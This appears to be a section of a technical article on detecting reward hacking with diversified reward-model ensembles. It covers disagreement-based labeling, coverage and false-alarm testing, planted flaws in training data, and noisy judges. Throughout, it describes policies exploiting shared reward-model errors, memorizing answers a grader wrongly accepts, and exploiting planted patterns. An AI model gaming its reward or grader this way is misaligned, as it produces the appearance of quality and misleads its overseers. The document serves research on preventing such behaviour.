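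Finding shared errors requires another source of information. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to change correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones that a reward model will accept. An attack counts as successful only if the accepted step is known to be incorrect. The same approach could therefore find errors that every member of an ensemble accepts, but only where correctness can be established.

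*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to recognize exploiting responses from the reward model's internal representations, while a policy searches for the reward model's weaknesses. The detector then lowers the reward for suspicious responses. A detector trained in one domain also helped to suppress exploits in others. Such a detector might catch an exploit that every ensemble member scores highly, provided the exploit resembles ones it was trained on.

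For ordinary tasks, the simplest safeguard is to label some high-scoring responses on which the members agree. If 5% of these responses contain a shared error, a random sample of 60 will include at least one about 95% of the time, though the labeler needs to be careful enough to notice the error.

### Collecting, labeling and retraining

Policy training keeps producing new responses, so developers can repeat the whole process in a cycle.

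1. Train the members on the labeled pairs, and reward disagreement on the current unlabeled set.
2. Optimize a policy against the ensemble and save checkpoints.
3. Collect responses from several checkpoints, and add best-of-n winners and searched responses.
4. Label perhaps 200 of the most disputed pairs, together with 60 high-scoring responses on which the members agree.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones, update the unlabeled set, retrain the members, and begin again from the original starting policy.

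Choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than choosing at random in Gleave and Irving's active-learning experiment, but that experiment used ordinary summaries. The case for it is stronger with responses that a policy has optimized, since disagreement was much more closely related to quality in the responses that Bukharin and colleagues found by search. But the 200 most disputed pairs may all show the same exploit, so sorting the disputes into kinds and labeling a few of each would give the members more varied examples.

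Evidence on whether retraining works is mixed. Adv-RM made reward hacking start later, but in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a reward model retrained on known exploits did not prevent it. The paper's method instead adds penalties during policy training and updates them as new patterns appear. This allowed longer training and produced better responses in counseling and creative writing. But the method can penalize a behavior only after it appears in the policy's responses, and a cycle that collects responses only from trained policies has the same delay.

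### When to label a dispute

Training every member on the same new label should reduce their disagreement on similar responses. This helps if the label is right, but a wrong label can spread an error from some members to all of them. Suppose three members score a padded answer 2 and one scores it 0. If hurried annotators prefer the padded answer and all four members train on that label, the fourth may start scoring it 2 as well, and taking the minimum score would no longer protect against the error.

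Labels are most useful when the exploit is common and someone can check the answer, for example by running code or looking up a claim. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time, which leaves roughly 33 wrong labels among 200. An expert who is right 95% of the time would mislabel about 10.

If nobody available can judge a dispute reliably, the developer should keep it as a warning by leaving the pair in the unlabeled set. Training then continues to reward disagreement about the pair, and using the lowest member's score or a variance penalty lowers the score of such responses. This also discourages good responses of the same kind, so a warning makes more sense for an unverified medical claim than for an unusual writing style. The developer should remove disputes about taste from the unlabeled set,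 because rewarding members for disagreeing about tone would only add false alarms.

### How an unlabeled set becomes stale

The policy's responses change as training continues, so an old set may no longer contain the flaws found in current responses. Suppose the first set contains many padded answers. The developer labels some of them, the members learn to reject padding, and the next policy starts to invent references instead. If no pair in the old set contrasts real references with invented ones, the members have not been trained to differ on invented references and may all score them highly.

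Afrin and Shihab's theory shows how this can weaken a guarantee based on old responses. If the average error of the ensemble's mean score is zero for a given prompt, the best of K responses will on average have a score that exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v · ln K)

where v is a limit on the variability of the error, similar to a variance. For K = 64 and v = 0.25, this is about 1.44. The guarantee still holds when a search reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centered on zero and v remains valid after everything that the search has learned. If the policy moves to responses for which v is 1, the limit doubles to 2.88. If it finds a shared error that consistently raises scores, the limit no longer applies.

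To check whether the unlabeled set is stale, the developer can train a small classifier to tell the policy's current responses from those in the set. If the classifier does this easily, the developer can read some of the responses it separates most confidently to see whether the difference is a new exploit or only a harmless change in style. The old responses are still worth keeping after new ones are collected. Pooling every round's comparisons worked best for Wolf and colleagues, and without the old examples a retrained ensemble might start rewarding padding again.

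## Testing whether disagreement catches what a policy exploits

It is easy to confirm that members trained to differ disagree more, but harder to show that the extra disagreement falls on responses that exploit the reward model. A developer can test this by choosing a disagreement threshold and measuring two percentages. Exploit coverage is the share of exploiting responses above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of good responses above it. Diversification has worked if it gives higher exploit coverage than a seed-only ensemble at the same false alarm rate.

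### Two ensembles at equal cost

The seed-only ensemble should have the same budget as the diversified one. If rewarding disagreement on unlabeled responses doubles the time of each training step, as it roughly does in DivDis, four diversified members take as much compute to train as eight seed-only members. But eight members take twice as much compute as four to score each response, so seed-only ensembles of both sizes are worth testing. If the diversified ensemble needs new labels, the seed-only ensemble should train on them too.

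Comparing ensembles with the same total number of answers can change the result. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in which language models reward their own answers. The total was fixed at 16 answers per problem, so a single model wrote all 16, while each member of a two-model ensemble wrote 8. Results improved only slightly from two members to four and began to level off or fall at eight, when each member could write only two answers.

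Ensemble members that differ only in their training seed tend to share many errors, so a good method should beat an ensemble of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared two Qwen judges trained with different seeds. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

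The developer then matches the members' score scales, using the same method and the same set-aside data for both ensembles. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing the scores before and after this step. If a trend in disagreement disappears once the scales match, the trend came from differences in scale.

### Collecting exploiting and good responses

Next, for each of the two ensembles, the developer trains one policy against a single member and another against the whole ensemble, for four policies in total. A policy trained against one member will exploit that member's errors, which the other members may catch. A policy trained against the whole ensemble exploits the errors that remain after the members' scores are combined. Both ensembles then score the responses of all four policies, so any difference in disagreement comes from the members. UP-RLHF left the source of this difference unclear.

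A held-out judge estimates the true quality of each response. It can be a stronger model, an exact checker or a group of people, as long as it plays no part in training. Bukharin and colleagues' strict definition of a successful attack also works here. An attack succeeds if the reward model scores the response above its average for the starting policy on that prompt and the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average. Their earlier definition counted every pair of responses that the two models ranked in opposite orders, but similar responses could meet it by chance.

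A response counts as good if both the reward model and the held-out judge score it above average. The developer leaves out everything in between, so the results apply only to clear cases.

The exploits and the good responses should come from the same prompts and the same stages of training. If most of the exploits come from late in training and most of the good responses from early on, an ensemble can separate them by disagreeing about anything unfamiliar. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking detectors, similarly warns that when test data pool several sources, a detector can do well by separating the easy exploits of one source from the easy harmless responses of another.

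The test should also include prompts that the policies trained on. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". One grader always accepted the same 35% of wrong answers, chosen so that they followed no pattern. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The models had memorized the accepted answers question by question, which a test on new questions alone would have missed.

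### Why the false alarm rates must match

In this example with invented numbers, the developer has collected 200 exploiting and 200 good responses and applies the same disagreement threshold to both ensembles.

| Ensemble | Exploiting responses flagged | Good responses flagged | Exploit coverage | False alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 40 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Diversified | 120 | 100 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

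The diversified ensemble catches three times as many exploits as the seed-only ensemble, but it also flags half of the good responses. It is only 1.2 times as likely to flag an exploiting response as a good one, compared with 2 times for the seed-only ensemble. Much of the increase in exploits caught may come from members that disagree more about everything.

The two ratios aren't directly comparable either, because the ratio usually falls as an ensemble flags more responses. A fair comparison raises the diversified ensemble's threshold until it also flags only 20 good responses, and then counts the exploits it still catches. The table doesn't contain that number, but we can estimate it by assuming that disagreement follows two normal curves of equal width, one for good responses and one for exploiting ones. Then

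coverage = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate) + d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The counts give d = 0.44 for the seed-only ensemble and 0.25 for the diversified one.

| False alarm rate | Seed-only coverage | Diversified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% (40 exploits) | 15% (30 exploits) |
| 50% | 67% (134 exploits) | 60% (120 exploits) |

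Under this assumption, the seed-only ensemble is better at both rates, but real disagreement may not fit it. If 70 of the exploits caused more disagreement among the diversified members than any good response did, the diversified ensemble would still catch all 70 at the higher threshold and would be the better one. Both possibilities are consistent with the original counts, so the developer has to measure coverage at a matched false alarm rate.

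Comparing detectors at the same threshold can be misleading. In *RH-Detect*, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of the harmless responses at a threshold of 0.5 because its suspicion scores were generally high. That rate alone can't show whether it was a poor detector or only needed a higher threshold. But it was also the weakest detector by a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, ranking a random exploit above a random harmless response 82% of the time, compared with 96% for the best three detectors.

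The developer should set the thresholds on half of the prompts and measure coverage on the other half. The example's 200 good responses are too few to split this way. Even with all 200, a false alarm rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between 40 and 30 exploits could easily be chance.

### Comparing the trained policies

High coverage doesn't guarantee a better policy, since a flagged response can still get a high reward if the penalty for disagreement is small. The held-out judge should also compare the policies trained against the two ensembles. Both ensembles need the same combining rule and KL penalty, because otherwise a stronger penalty could account for any improvement.

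Each training run counts as one observation, however many prompts the developer uses to evaluate it. Afrin and Shihab ran a small experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compared choosing prompts on which judges disagreed with choosing prompts at random. Choosing by disagreement gave higher scores with all three pairs of training seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. But with three pairs, the exact test they used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, even when every difference has the same sign. With six pairs, the minimum is about 0.03.

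Counting every judge's vote as a separate observation causes a similar mistake. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare preferred and rejected responses. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference, but a test that treated each pair of responses as one observation did not.

### Repeating the test under stronger optimization

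An ensemble can pass at one level of optimization and fail at the next, so the developer repeats the test with a larger n, more training steps or a smaller KL penalty. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why this matters for best-of-n. Let u be the rank of a response's score among all possible responses to a prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank of the best-of-n winner then has the density

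n · uⁿ⁻¹

At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. An error confined to the top 0.1% can affect at most 1.6% of winners at n = 16, but up to 63% at n = 1,000.

In one experiment, a Tulu reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model saw both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and did not decline significantly after that. When it saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. In public data from several verifiable tasks, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation, so the developer should test the kinds of tasks the policy will face.

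A single set of 256 responses per prompt is enough to estimate the winner's true quality for every n up to 256. Even if quality rises steadily over that range, the set can't show that a larger n is safe, because the responses that would cause a decline may be too rare to appear in it.

The developer should set new thresholds at each level, since good responses also change as optimization gets stronger. If coverage falls while the false alarm rate stays at 10%, the policy is probably moving towards errors that all the members share.

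### Planting a flaw

When the test uses natural exploits, the held-out judge may mislabel some responses. A planted flaw avoids this problem because the developer knows what it looks like. Suppose the training data consist of 60,000 comparisons between solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. In 3,000 of them, the developer could add the phrase "this is the standard result" to one solution and label that solution as better, whether or not it is correct. A text search can then find the phrase in the policy's responses, and an exact checker can identify the wrong answers.

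The developer should count wrong answers that contain the phrase as exploits and calculate a separate false alarm rate for correct answers that contain it, since those are good responses. If an ensemble flags these correct answers as often as the wrong ones, its members disagree about the phrase rather than about correctness.

Two control experiments show whether the test works. If the flaw is in only one of four members' training data, coverage should be high because the other three can score the exploits correctly. If it is in all four members' data, a seed-only ensemble should have low coverage. The diversified ensemble then trains on the same flawed data, and its gain in coverage over the seed-only ensemble measures how well its method keeps members from all learning the same shortcut.

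Very few labels may be enough to plant a flaw. Yue and Vance built a grader that copied a real judge's verdicts on 750 training questions, except for 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Of the new questions of this kind whose answers a Llama model had known before training, it later refused 5% when the grader had accepted all 12 answers and 90% when the grader had rejected them all. This flaw made the policy avoid good answers rather than exploit bad ones, but the method would also work for exploits.

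The policy also has to find the flaw during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, planted 14 useless patterns, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2,000 examples, most of them its own correct answers, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set. They then trained it against a judge model while an exact checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were really correct. For each pattern, they had calculated

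exposure = (responses per training step) × (share with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts)

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. In just 6 of those 12 runs, that pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often.

Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only when its rate was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. They also included one judge that policies had exploited in other researchers' work and one that almost never accepted the patterns. Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, but in none of the 12 with easy problems. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, which gives it much more influence on training. A test with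 easy prompts could therefore make any ensemble look safe.

These experiments used single judges, but the formula suggests that an ensemble could pass a test only because the test is too short. Suppose 2% of the 256 responses in each step contain a flaw. A single judge that accepts 60% of the flawed responses rewards about 3 per step, while an ensemble that accepts 12% rewards about 0.6. In the main runs, policies began to exploit a pattern after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. At constant rates, 300 rewarded responses would take about 100 steps with the single judge and 490 with the ensemble, so a 300-step run would miss the ensemble's failure.

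A policy can also earn reward from a flaw without learning to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares policies trained with a flawed set of code tests to policies trained with a stricter set. The flawed tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward in training, but the two groups of policies differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The extra reward seems to have come mostly from mistakes that the policies already made before training. Before comparing ensembles, the developer should therefore check that training against a single flawed member makes a policy produce the planted flaw more often.

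### Why the members' scores cannot reveal a shared error

Coverage depends on an outside judgement of which responses are exploits. Afrin and Shihab's proof that the members' scores cannot replace it is short. A member's score is the response's true quality q plus the member's error eⱼ, and for any amount h,

q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

Moving the same amount from every member's error to the true quality therefore leaves all the scores unchanged. The amount can differ between responses, and if it averages zero over the responses to a prompt, each member's average error also stays the same. The next table shows two members' scores for two equally common responses, and two explanations that fit the scores exactly.

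| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of members 1 and 2 | 2.1 and 1.9 | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Small errors: true quality | 2 | 1 |
| Small errors: errors of members 1 and 2 | +0.1 and −0.1 | −0.1 and +0.1 |
| Large shared errors: true quality | 1 | 2 |
| Large shared errors: errors of members 1 and 2 | +1.1 and +0.9 | −1.1 and −0.9 |

A is the better response if the errors are small, but if the members share large errors, B is better and A is an exploit. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from them, including the mean, the minimum and the disagreement, can distinguish the two. Some methods make progress by assuming a particular structure for the errors, but we can't confirm that assumption from the scores.

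If a single exact outside check shows that A is worse than B in this example, the members must share an error. Outside checks can also show where shared errors are concentrated. Kohli found that, on the items all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were false verdicts of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of all items. A developer who finds a similar cluster knows which kind of response to collect next.

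### How a noisy judge imitates shared error

When the outside check is another model, its mistakes affect the estimated errors of all members equally. Suppose the judge rates a response at q + η, where η is its own error. The developer subtracts this rating from each member's score and gets

(q + eⱼ) − (q + η) = eⱼ − η

The term −η is the same for every member, so it is indistinguishable from a shared error and doesn't change how much the members disagree.

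A judge's errors can make a good ensemble look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 high-scoring responses are exploits, and the ensemble flags 60% of the exploits and 10% of the good responses. A judge that is right 90% of the time will label 90 of the exploits correctly and mislabel 90 good responses as exploits. Of these 180 responses, the ensemble flags 54 real exploits and 9 good responses, so its measured coverage is 35% instead of 60%. The developer might conclude that the ensemble's members share many errors, when the judge's mistakes caused the low figure.

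Afrin and Shihab suggest using two judges. The developer subtracts each judge's rating from the ensemble's mean score and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences. If the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the judges' errors cancel out on average, so the covariance estimates the variance of the ensemble's error. In a simulation with four members, the true variance was 0.625.

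| Variance of each judge's noise | Estimate from one judge | Estimate from two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Two independent judges are hard to find. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models was only 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate. A strong model is probably better paired with an exact checker or a careful group of people than with another strong model.

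A judge that shares errors with the ensemble causes the opposite problem, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction and go undetected. A judge that is weaker than the policy can also mistake good responses for exploits. Kim and colleagues found that judges underestimated models more accurate than themselves because they failed to recognize correct answers to questions they got wrong. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

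A small outside check can find shared errors, but it can't yet guarantee that few remain. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal upper limit on the ensemble's error and applied it to mathematics problems. With 80 prompts, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically only 0.017. They calculated that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of responses.

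### An audit of five judges

Afrin and Shihab's comparison of combining rules on GSM8K was part of a larger audit. They tested every possible ensemble from a set of five reward models, 31 in all, counting the five single models. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 prompts, and each ensemble chose one answer per prompt. They checked each chosen answer against the known solution. They also averaged the results over all ensembles of the same size, which separated the effect of adding more reward models from the effect of adding a particularly good one.

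The final test used 120 of the prompts. All five judges together chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overstatement, the amount by which a chosen answer's score exceeded its true quality, fell by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). The ensemble's scores were therefore much less inflated, but it was only slightly better at choosing answers. This can happen because lowering an answer's inflated score improves the choice only if a better answer then scores highest.

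No combining rule clearly beat the plain mean, which chose a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test prompts. Using the single judge that had looked best on earlier data was 2.5 points worse, and CARE, a method for inferring shared causes of error from the scores, was 0.8 points worse. The rules that weighted or penalized scores were 0.8 points better. All of these differences could be due to chance, and 0.8 points is one prompt.

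The main limit of this audit is the weak generator, which was right only 3% of the time. On 59% of the prompts, none of its 32 answers was correct, so no ensemble could have chosen a correct one. A weak generator is also a poor source of exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, points out that a policy too weak to produce the response that triggers an error can't exploit that error. The audit covered one task and one generator, and it didn't include policy training. It measured the benefit of adding ready-made judges, so it doesn't show whether one way of making members differ works better than another.

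### Recent tests with policy training

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained policies against several kinds of diversified reward model ensembles and compared the ensembles' exploit coverage at equal false alarm rates. The experiment with evaluators from four model families trained a policy but had no comparison ensemble whose members differed only in random seed. The ensemble in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* is made up of policies that reward themselves rather than separately trained reward models. Its members started out identical, and training them separately on different parts of the data quickly made their answers diverge.

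Yue and Vance used reinforcement learning to train policies on the majority vote of a panel of five judges from different developers. All the judges were strict, and many of them doubted the same correct answers about the capitals of former states. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers of this kind. The policies trained on its votes refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known, while those trained on single judges refused 53% to 82% and 89% to 98%. Yue and Vance could see the problem only by counting refusals separately for each kind of question, because it did not show in accuracy or the overall refusal rate.
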